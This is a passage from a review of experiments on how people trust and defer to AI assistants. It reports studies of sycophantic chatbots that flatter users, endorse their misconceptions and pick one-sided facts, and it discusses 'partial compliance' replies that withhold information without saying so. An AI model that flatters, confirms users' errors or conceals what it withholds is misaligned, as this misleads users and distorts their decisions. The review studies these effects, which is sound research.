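| **Flat refusal** | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

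Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, in which the assistant gives general information without details that someone could act on. By their definition, the assistant seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it doesn't say that it is withholding anything. Participants still rated such replies about as transparent as a refusal that openly gave its reason. A user who mistakes a vague answer for the best one available will misjudge what the assistant knows, so the best-liked way of refusing may be a bad basis for deference.

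In at least one study, people trusted a robot far more when it refused an unsafe command than when it obeyed. Participants in *When Robots Say No* (2025) read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot such a command. They rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it proposed a safer alternative. The danger in these scenarios was obvious, whereas Zheng's participants had asked ordinary questions. Participants in the robot study were also reading about someone else's command, so the refusal did not deny them anything they wanted.

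Admitting ignorance seems to do little harm to an assistant's reputation, even when people dislike it at the time. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 108 people who decided whether phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. On ambiguous phrases, the system gave the right label, the wrong label or none, depending on the group. Ratings of its competence and trustworthiness did not differ detectably between groups. Participants labelled 69% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with no suggestion, 76% with right suggestions and only 42% with wrong ones. More than half of those who got wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

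Declining to answer doesn't always make people think better of an AI. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw an AI's replies to 18 questions. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, but didn't reliably help when refusals were frequent. Refusals had no detectable effect on people's overall opinion of the AI or on how accurate they thought its other answers were.

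That last result doesn't show that the participants failed to appreciate caution. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the AI's refusals had not made its remaining answers any more reliable. To test whether people reward selective caution, researchers would need an AI that declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### What happens to the next piece of advice

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction, trust ratings or votes. Even Zheng's question about using the chatbot again concerns the choice of advisor rather than deference. Papenmeier and colleagues measured decisions but didn't test whether getting no suggestion for one phrase changed how people treated the system's suggestion for the next. Nahar and colleagues showed the replies in random order, so, as they note, they couldn't examine how a refusal affected people's view of later answers.

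In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding advice affects later deference. They gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice from an AI. They told one group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed likely to help, and for that group it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group got advice every time. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice under the same rules, and the researchers recorded whether people switched to the recommended option.

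The results depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 with the most confidence in their financial skills, the share who switched rose from 38.2% when the AI had always advised to 53.3% when it had sometimes withheld advice. Among the other 340, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample, but the difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

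Wolczynski and colleagues favour the explanation that weighing advice is tiring and the decisions without advice gave confident people a rest, rather than that confident people respect an advisor that knows when to keep quiet. Their acceptance of advice fell over time when the AI always advised, and withholding some advice mostly prevented the fall. The group that always received advice also had another reason to be irritated. On two of the middle decisions, the AI recommended a particular good option whatever the participant had chosen, so it told some people who had already chosen well to switch to something equally good. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from this needless disagreement rather than from the AI's restraint with the other group.

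The AI in this experiment withheld advice under a policy it had announced in advance, and did not object to anything participants wanted to do. No study appears to have tested whether people give an assistant's advice more or less weight after it has refused them on ethical grounds. An experiment could have an assistant refuse one request from half the participants, then give everyone the same advice on an unrelated question. Researchers could then compare how far each group moves toward that advice.

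## Do people trust an agreeable assistant less?

In some experiments, people trusted an agreeing assistant less than the alternative. This fits the theory that an assistant that agrees with everyone should lose authority, because its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right. In other experiments, people trusted the agreeing assistant more. Much of the conflict comes from what it was compared with. An agreeing assistant compares well with one that condemns the user, but not necessarily with one that is balanced or mildly supportive.

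Nearly all of these experiments measured trust with questionnaires, so they show what people thought of the assistant, not how much weight they gave its advice.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but the language model GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read either a reply that defended the poster or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the user's actions either as reasonable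 and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of agreement in points, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to make amends** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
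| **Quality of the response** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Trust in the advisor's ability** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in the advisor's character** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| **Would ask it again** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covered only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people. Its estimates for the outcomes in the table match the published ones.

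The questions about ability covered whether the advisor was capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous, and those about character covered qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. Agreement raised both kinds of trust by similar amounts, so people saw the agreeing advisor as more capable as well as better-intentioned.

In the first experiment, the researchers also rewrote the replies in the casual tone of a close friend. The warmer tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, much as friendliness had little effect on decisions in the experiments on tone. It may have affected trust in the advisor's character. The published estimates imply that agreement raised this kind of trust by about 0.6 points when the tone was machine-like and hardly at all when it was warm, though this result only just reached significance. The preprint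 reported a similar pattern for willingness to ask the AI again, but the published version, which corrects for the number of outcomes tested, does not.

In the second experiment, people trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it, especially on questions of character (by 1.09 points). But agreement changed their view of the dispute just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

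Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments had no neutral baseline, because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The results show that people trust an advisor more when it takes their side than when it tells them they behaved badly, but not whether agreement raised trust, disapproval lowered it, or both.

### When flattery goes too far

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used a finer scale. They wrote five kinds of reply to people describing a conflict, with help from an AI:

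- **Critical:** questions the user's view.
- **Neutral:** neither supports nor opposes it.
- **Affirmative:** politely supports it, within limits.
- **Sycophantic:** praises the user and takes their side.
- **Hyper-sycophantic:** glorifies the user's view.

One group of 501 people read a series of conflicts about personal life, and another group of 502 read a series about work. Both groups rated the reply to each conflict for trust, competence, warmth and sycophancy.

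Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the flattery grew heavier, most clearly in conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks. Perceived warmth also peaked at the affirmative level and usually fell after that, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most extreme flattery. Someone whose friend has hurt them may take even exaggerated support as kindness.

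People in this experiment almost certainly noticed the flattery, because after each reply they had to say whether the praise felt exaggerated and whether the AI would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong. Thinking about these questions may have led them to give lower trust ratings than if they had simply enjoyed the compliment. The five levels also changed manner and stance together, so it's unclear whether people objected to the praise or to the agreement.

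### Combining praise with agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied an AI's agreement and friendliness separately. They had 224 Americans chat with the AI about driverless cars for about six minutes on average. The AI always opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued only for the participant's side or kept giving both sides, and either praised the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone.

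Participants then rated how authentic the AI seemed, for example whether its messages felt insincere. The averages, out of 7, were:

| | Argued the participant's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **With praise** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **In a neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found an agreeing assistant less authentic than a balanced one when it also gave praise, and more authentic when it didn't. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Judging by the paper's standard errors, though, neither effect would be significant by itself, so the pattern needs replication.

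Participants' comments fit the pattern. Among those whose AI praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half the group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared the AI to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. In contrast, one man whose AI agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points.

The evidence that trust changed is weaker. Sun and Wang report a statistical model in which stance and tone affect trust through how authentic the AI seemed, but they don't report a direct comparison of trust between the four groups. The model also includes a second path, through irritation and resistance. People whose AI agreed with them felt less of both than people whose AI gave both sides (2.09 versus 2.75 on the researchers' scale), and lower scores went with higher trust in the AI's ability. The estimated gain from this path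 is larger than the loss from seeming fake, so even an assistant that combined praise with agreement may not have lost trust overall.

The difference in praise also seems to have been slight. Participants rated how complimentary the AI was, giving the praising one 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, which is hard to reconcile with their standard errors.

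### The price of candour

A developer deciding whether to make an assistant less agreeable needs to compare it with the assistant people already use. Naveed and Fain (2026) made that comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The candid version put accuracy ahead of agreement, pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning and kept its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

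The researchers first tested how each version responded when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer from the one it had given. They also had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The table shows the test results and any changes in people's opinions.

| | Candid | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
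|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct on general-knowledge questions, no pressure** | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| **Correct after repeated challenges** | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| **Discussions in which the person's opinion changed** | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| **Discussions after which the person was less confident** | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but the strongly sycophantic one gave up nearly all its correct answers when challenged. Users still preferred it to the candid version in some respects. On five-point scales, they rated the strongly sycophantic version 4.47 for respecting their viewpoint and the candid version 3.66. They rated the default version 4.26 for trust and the candid version 3.73. They were also less satisfied with the candid version than with any other.

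Extra sycophancy brought no detectable gain over the default, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable. On three sets of test questions, the default's answers matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so the results don't show that people trusted the candid version less because it was accurate. It may have lost trust because it pushed back, but its instructions also told it to be brief and to skip unnecessary praise, so its manner may have contributed too. Naveed and Fain say that their experiment can't separate the two effects.

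Despite the lower trust, there was no detectable difference in how often people changed their minds. The candid version seemed more likely to leave people less sure of themselves, although the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). Disagreement from a good advisor ought to have that effect on some people. When another 198 people worked on emails, the candid version's feedback led them to add about 15 words per draft, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions. An AI grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails.

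### What explains the conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that might explain their results.

| Experiment | Agreement compared with | Whose problem | Format | How visible the flattery was | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheng, imagined disputes** | Disapproval | Someone else's, imagined as one's own | Reading | Low: one reply | Higher |
| **Cheng, live chat** | Disapproval | One's own | Live chat | Low: one assistant | Higher |
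| **Yu and Rau** | Four other levels of support | Supplied conflicts | Reading | High: direct questions about flattery | Rose, then fell |
| **Sun and Wang** | Balance | One's opinion on a public issue | Live chat | Higher with praise | Depended on tone, through authenticity |
| **Naveed and Fain** | The default model and a candid one | One's opinion on policy | Live chat | Unclear: three chats with one assistant | Lowest for the candid version |

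We can largely rule out two of these differences as the main reason Yu and Rau's readers reacted against flattery. One is that they read flattery of someone else, which people may dislike even if they like being flattered themselves, as Vonk's research on flattery between people would suggest. The other is that they saw the flattery on the page, and it may work better in a live conversation. But Cheng's participants trusted the agreeing advisor more in both settings, and by similar amounts.

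*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) included the neutral condition that Cheng's experiments lacked. In the study, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a chatbot that always agreed, always disagreed or gave arguments for both sides. Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot less than the other two. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that much of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from people trusting a critical assistant less.

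The amount of flattery matters too. Cheng's agreeing assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, whereas Yu and Rau deliberately made their most extreme replies excessive. All of these results would fit a single curve in which trust is low when an assistant condemns the user, rises as it becomes neutral or mildly supportive, levels off, and eventually falls if the flattery becomes blatant. Cheng's experiments compare the bottom of this curve with a point somewhere near the top. Naveed and Fain's default model may already be on the flat part, where more agreement makes little difference.

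Yu and Rau also gave 20 real conflicts to ten commercial models and had the same models rate all the replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, at just over 4.3 out of 7. The models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts, and people also seemed to mind flattery less when the conflict was personal.

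### Why disagreement costs trust

Trusting an advisor less because it disagrees can be reasonable rather than vain. Suppose a user is 80% sure which of two answers is right, and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong (right 90% of the time) or weak (guessing at random). A strong assistant will agree with this user 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a weak one 50%. The chance that the assistant is strong therefore falls from 50% to 34% if it disagrees, and rises to 60% if it agrees.

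This reasoning fails when users are overconfident, or when the assistant would have agreed whatever they said. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving machine-learning problems with two chatbots, describes an overconfident participant who thought a model couldn't be overfitting (memorising its training data instead of learning a general pattern) because it had only six features. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, the participant kept the mistaken belief and rated the chatbot low on reliability for contradicting them.

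Disagreement can also make an assistant seem more competent, even as it reduces trust. Song's students often described the disagreeing chatbot as reasoning well, and the agreeing one as friendly and kind. Students also changed their opinions most often after using the disagreeing chatbot. With it, 59% moved from their original position, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one, though only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. We would expect fewer changes with an agreeing chatbot anyway, because it gives people no reason to move. Still, the chatbot that students trusted least did not necessarily have the least influence.

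### Do people discount agreement only when they notice it?

Another possible explanation is that people discount flattery when they notice it, but usually don't notice it. Yu and Rau's readers, who had to think about flattery, trusted the flattering replies less. In Sun and Wang's experiment, participants may have been suspicious of agreement that came with praise, but taken agreement in a neutral tone as an honest opinion.

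There is good evidence that people often don't notice when an assistant is sycophantic. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the AI about equally often whether or not it agreed with them. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated the more and less sycophantic chatbots similarly high for helpfulness and reliability. They tended to attribute differences in the replies to the task or to how they had phrased their prompts.

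Yu and Rau's experiment doesn't show that noticing flattery lowers trust, because the most noticeable flattery was also the most extreme. People may have disliked it for other reasons, such as its lack of useful analysis. A better test would keep the flattery constant and change only whether people know about it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same agreeing AI that Cheng's team had used. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

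The first banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the AI's character by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its ability by 0.11. Judging by the confidence intervals in Cheng's live-chat experiment, agreement had raised each kind of trust by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to disapproval. The warnings therefore seem to have removed more than half of the gain in trust in the AI's character, but only about a third of the gain in trust in its ability. This is a rough comparison between separate experiments, but it makes sense that a warning about flattery would mainly make people doubt an assistant's sincerity.

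The explanation is partly right, because people trust an agreeing assistant a little less when someone points out what it may be doing. But the warnings didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Feeling in the right fell by less than 0.1 standard deviations, whereas agreement had raised it by about 0.6 in Cheng's live chat. The warnings may have helped slightly more than the experiment measured, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of agreement.

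A banner may also be a poor way to make people notice flattery. Participants could accept its warning that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong and still believe that they themselves were right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people tend to think others are more susceptible to influence than they are. A stronger test would show participants the same assistant taking the other person's side in the same quarrel, which would make it hard for them to believe that the assistant had agreed with them on the merits.

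Some people notice flattery and don't mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what ChatGPT users wrote about its sycophancy, found positive feelings in about 10.0% of discussions and serious concerns in 9.5%. Only 1.3% reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust. This figure is probably too low, because people who lose trust don't always mention it. But the positive comments suggest that noticing flattery isn't always enough to put people off. Some users compared the sycophancy to techniques that therapists use.

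Such users may want something other than accurate advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, rather than because its advice was better. After three weeks of using a sycophantic AI, participants were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. In the warning-label experiment, the banners had no detectable effect on how understood and cared for people felt.

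## Does an agreeable assistant change what people decide?

Ratings of an assistant are a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind. In Sun and Wang's driverless-car experiment, the style of agreement seemed to affect trust, but people's attitudes to the cars barely changed. Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the candid assistant less than the default one but changed their opinions about equally often with both. How often people change their opinions also doesn't show which way they move. They moved further from neutral in 28% of discussions with the default assistant and 19% with the candid one.

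To find out whether agreement changes decisions, researchers need to know what people were inclined to do before the conversation and what similar people decide without a conversation.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded both for about 1,500 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. The 30 included dividing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund, and choosing how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Most had real money at stake.

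Participants first said which of two options they were leaning toward, such as sending the stranger a small or a substantial amount. They made about a third of their final choices straight away, and the rest after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either a default version or one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

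The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices, and had another language model record which ones each chatbot raised. The default chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and in all 30 tasks it flattered users more than it criticised them.

This slant did not carry over into decisions. It would have pushed people who leaned opposite ways further apart, but the default chatbot brought them closer together. Those leaning toward a higher number chose one 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without a chat, and those leaning toward a lower number chose one 0.10 higher.

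| | No chat | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning** | – | 62% | 77% |
| **Gap between people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations)** | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The default chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap (0.22 standard deviations). The more sycophantic one had no detectable effect compared with no chat, and its confidence interval rules out any widening of more than about 0.04. But the difference between the two chatbots was highly significant, so the added sycophancy did affect participants. It cancelled the default chatbot's effect without pushing people further toward their first inclination.

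The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The closest to an exception was the task asking how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the default chatbot seemed to widen the gap (p = 0.054). The result didn't differ detectably between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and those that depended on taste.

Few specialists predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science. Most correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring people together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

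The 0.22 estimate probably overstates the effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and most people pick the option they were leaning toward. In these tasks, almost any change of mind narrows the gap, even a careless one. When the researchers used how sure people were about the better option instead of their choices, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13 in otherwise similar analyses. The narrowing is still clear, but about a third smaller.

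### Why a slanted chatbot pulled people back

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its slant. For example, one participant was leaning toward taking on many counting jobs. The default chatbot agreed that this could raise their earnings but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect.

A warning like this can matter more than several supporting arguments, because people have usually thought of more reasons for their own leaning than against it. Suppose a participant who leans toward taking on more jobs has already thought of four reasons for doing so and none against. If a chatbot gives five reasons for, including those four, and three against, the participant learns one new reason for and three against. A more sycophantic chatbot might give six reasons for, including the same four, and two against. The participant then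 learns two new reasons on each side, and the effects roughly cancel. The proportions of reasons for and against in this example are close to the real ones, but nobody measured which arguments participants already knew.

Several findings support the explanation. In tasks with correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot than without a chat. A chatbot's share of supporting arguments predicted its effect on decisions better than its agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The flattery result fits the experiments on tone, in which praise and emojis mostly did not change decisions.

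The main alternative explanations fit the results less well. If people had simply benefited from extra time to think, both chatbots should have helped. If flattery had backfired by making people suspicious, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more. People may also have corrected for the slant, as buyers do with advertisements, but there is little sign that they did so deliberately. Participants who named sycophancy as a major concern about AI were affected about as much as those who did not.

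Conlon and Schwardmann's argument is weaker where it treats people's greater certainty after a chat as a sign that they had learned something. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the default one did, yet it seemed to improve accuracy less, so feeling surer is poor evidence of having learned more. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, likewise report a trade-off between confidence and competence when people use AI for moral reasoning.

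It is also unclear whether the chatbot improved decisions that have no correct answer. If one person is inclined to give a stranger a lot and another only a little, both may be right about what they want. A chatbot that moves both toward a middle amount may have reminded them of something they care about, or it may just have made their choices more alike.

### Whether people want more agreement

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one, by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. About 65% of the time, people said they would like to use the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy lowered this by only 1.5 percentage points. These results suggest that a company would gain little by making an already agreeable model more sycophantic, but they don't show that people dislike sycophancy.

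The default chatbot was fairly typical of the models people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

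People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less, so heavy users don't seem especially vulnerable in decisions like these. But most participants had little personal stake in the answers. Someone who misjudges a tax bill in an experiment can change the figure without embarrassment, while someone who has fallen out with a sister may have to admit a fault to change their mind. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may do more harm in decisions tied to a person's identity or ego.

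### When agreement replaces a correction

*Invisible Saboteurs* found that a more sycophantic chatbot led to worse results. In the study, 24 students with only a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

A separate language model, which had the solutions, read the students' messages and listed any misconceptions it found. The more sycophantic chatbot then endorsed those misconceptions, while the other corrected them. If a student had no misconceptions, the two chatbots were supposed to behave alike.

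The students performed significantly worse with the more sycophantic chatbot. They relied on both chatbots to a similar degree, but they relied too heavily on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the more sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one. Agreement therefore doesn't seem to have made the students more deferential. They followed both chatbots, but the more sycophantic one endorsed their mistakes. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two.

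Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help. The less sycophantic one also had an unusual advantage, because it received a list of misconceptions prepared with access to the solutions. Without such a list, a candid assistant would sometimes miss an error or correct something that was right.

These results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's. Their default chatbot usually favoured the user's leaning but still raised objections, whereas the sycophantic chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* withheld the correction the student needed. The outcome in both experiments depended on how much useful information reached the user.

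An assistant can also repeat people's mistakes without being told to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by importance in imagined survival situations. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with experts' rankings.

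Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's advice. When the AI repeated a larger share of a participant's mistakes, the final ranking also tended to be less accurate. These are correlations, and GPT-4o might have made some of the same mistakes on its own. Still, the people who most needed good advice, those with worse first rankings, tended to get worse advice.

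Training gave limited protection. Some participants learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. Compared with people who had only general training, they less often saw the AI give their wrong items the same ranks, but the AI was about as likely as before to include those items somewhere in its list.

### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots pushed people further towards the political positions they already favoured and made them more certain of their views. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effects.

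The sycophantic chatbots in the political experiments had special instructions to agree. Standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary. The apparent conflict with their findings is therefore mainly about strongly sycophantic chatbots, which made political attitudes more extreme but left economic choices roughly the same as without a chat.

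The topic may explain this remaining difference. People usually know which side they are on in politics, and may be less open to the objections that a sycophantic chatbot still raises. The studies also measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes, which participants could express more strongly without losing money, while most of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied affected what participants or someone else earned.

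The two teams agree on why sycophantic chatbots affect people's views. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. So an assistant could stop complimenting people and still distort their opinions if it kept choosing facts that supported their existing views. Users might not notice, because participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

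The choice of comparison matters as much for decisions as it did for trust. Affirmation and challenge may each have separate effects, so Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming AI with neutral AI and added a challenging version in two studies. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, so their results can't show whether an agreeable assistant leaves someone less willing to make amends than no assistant. They also measured only what people said they would do.

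The effects may also depend on the task. Naveed and Fain cite *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, among research showing that more agreement doesn't always increase trust or improve outcomes.

### Deferring to an assistant or being confirmed by it

If an assistant's advice contradicts a user and the user moves toward it, the advice probably had some influence. When the advice agrees with the user, the weight on advice is undefined, and researchers can usually measure only whether the user became more certain or more extreme, which can happen without deference.

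People can become surer of their own view when an assistant agrees with them, even if they don't defer to it. Suppose two people each estimate that a paint job will take 40 hours, and an assistant tells both that this sounds right. Both keep their estimate and feel surer of it. One defers to the assistant, treating its answer as a second opinion because they think it knows a lot about painting. The other has no view of its ability, but likes hearing the estimate repeated and stops looking for problems with it.

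The best way to prevent harm depends on whether people defer to the assistant or only have their existing views confirmed by it. If they defer, telling them that the assistant agrees with everyone should help, because its agreement is then worthless as evidence. The same warning may do little for people whose views are only being confirmed, because they were never relying on the assistant's judgement.

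A participant's final answer can also closely match the advice without having been influenced by it. In the survival task, GPT-4o's recommendations partly copied participants' first rankings, so someone who ignored the AI completely could still submit a final ranking similar to its advice.

Researchers can look for deference by changing how much people trust the source while keeping its message the same, since deference should rise and fall with trust. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, labeling the source as human raised trust and warning people about sycophancy lowered it, but neither reliably changed the effect of agreement on how right people felt. This suggests that much of that effect was not deference.

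They don't prove it, because an argument in the user's favour can also persuade on its merits. The human label raised trust in the advisor's character most, so if deference depends mainly on perceived competence, the label may not have changed deference much.

The number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths comes closer to a case of confirmation without deference. Participants had to believe that the chatbot's sequences followed the hidden rule, but the choice of sequences could mislead them even if they didn't trust the chatbot's assessment of their guess.

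### An experiment that could tell them apart

A two-stage experiment could separate deference from confirmation. In the first stage, an assistant would agree with half the participants on a set of questions and give the other half its own answers. The researchers would choose the questions so that the assistant was right equally often for both groups. In the second stage, the assistant would give everyone independent advice on new questions, always the same distance from each participant's first estimate. If agreement had increased the assistant's authority, the first group should give this advice more weight than the second.

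A simple comparison of the two groups could still mislead, because agreement might also make people think better of their own judgement. Suppose a user thinks their own estimates and the assistant's both have an error spread of 20 hours. Under the benchmark for numerical estimates, the best weight on the advice is then 0.5. The weight falls to 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, if repeated agreement convinces the user that their own spread is only 10 hours, and rises to 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, if it convinces them instead that the assistant's spread is 10 hours.

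If agreement raises people's opinion of both themselves and the assistant, the effects cancel and the weight stays at 0.5. To detect this, some participants should get the second-stage advice from an assistant they haven't used before. The first assistant's agreement may have raised their opinion of themselves, but it gives them no reason to think better of the new one.

| What agreement changed | Weight on the familiar assistant | Weight on a new assistant |
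|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Only the user's confidence in their own estimates** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Only the user's belief in the assistant's accuracy** | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Both** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The table depends on users treating the new assistant as a separate source. If they think all chatbots are alike, respect for the first assistant may carry over to the new one, so the researchers might also use a human advisor.

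Existing experiments include parts of this design. Jones and colleagues varied how often an advisor had been right before its final disagreement with the participant, but not how often it had agreed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both the default and the more sycophantic chatbot but didn't know which was which, so they had little chance to give either one a reputation. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, focusing on economic decisions.

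*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) measured trust through the decisions participants made during a three-part task, which some completed with a version of GPT customised to be sycophantic. It excluded the work of participants whose sycophantic GPT malfunctioned and put accuracy first, so the analysis left out the cases in which an agreeable assistant had begun to give independent advice.

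## Do confident assistants get more deference than they deserve?

An assistant can influence people by sounding sure, whether or not it agrees with them. The curt assistant in the painting example says only that the job will take 60 hours, and many users would assume it has good grounds for the figure. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge.

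In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks it gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and its confidence affected how much they thought it knew.

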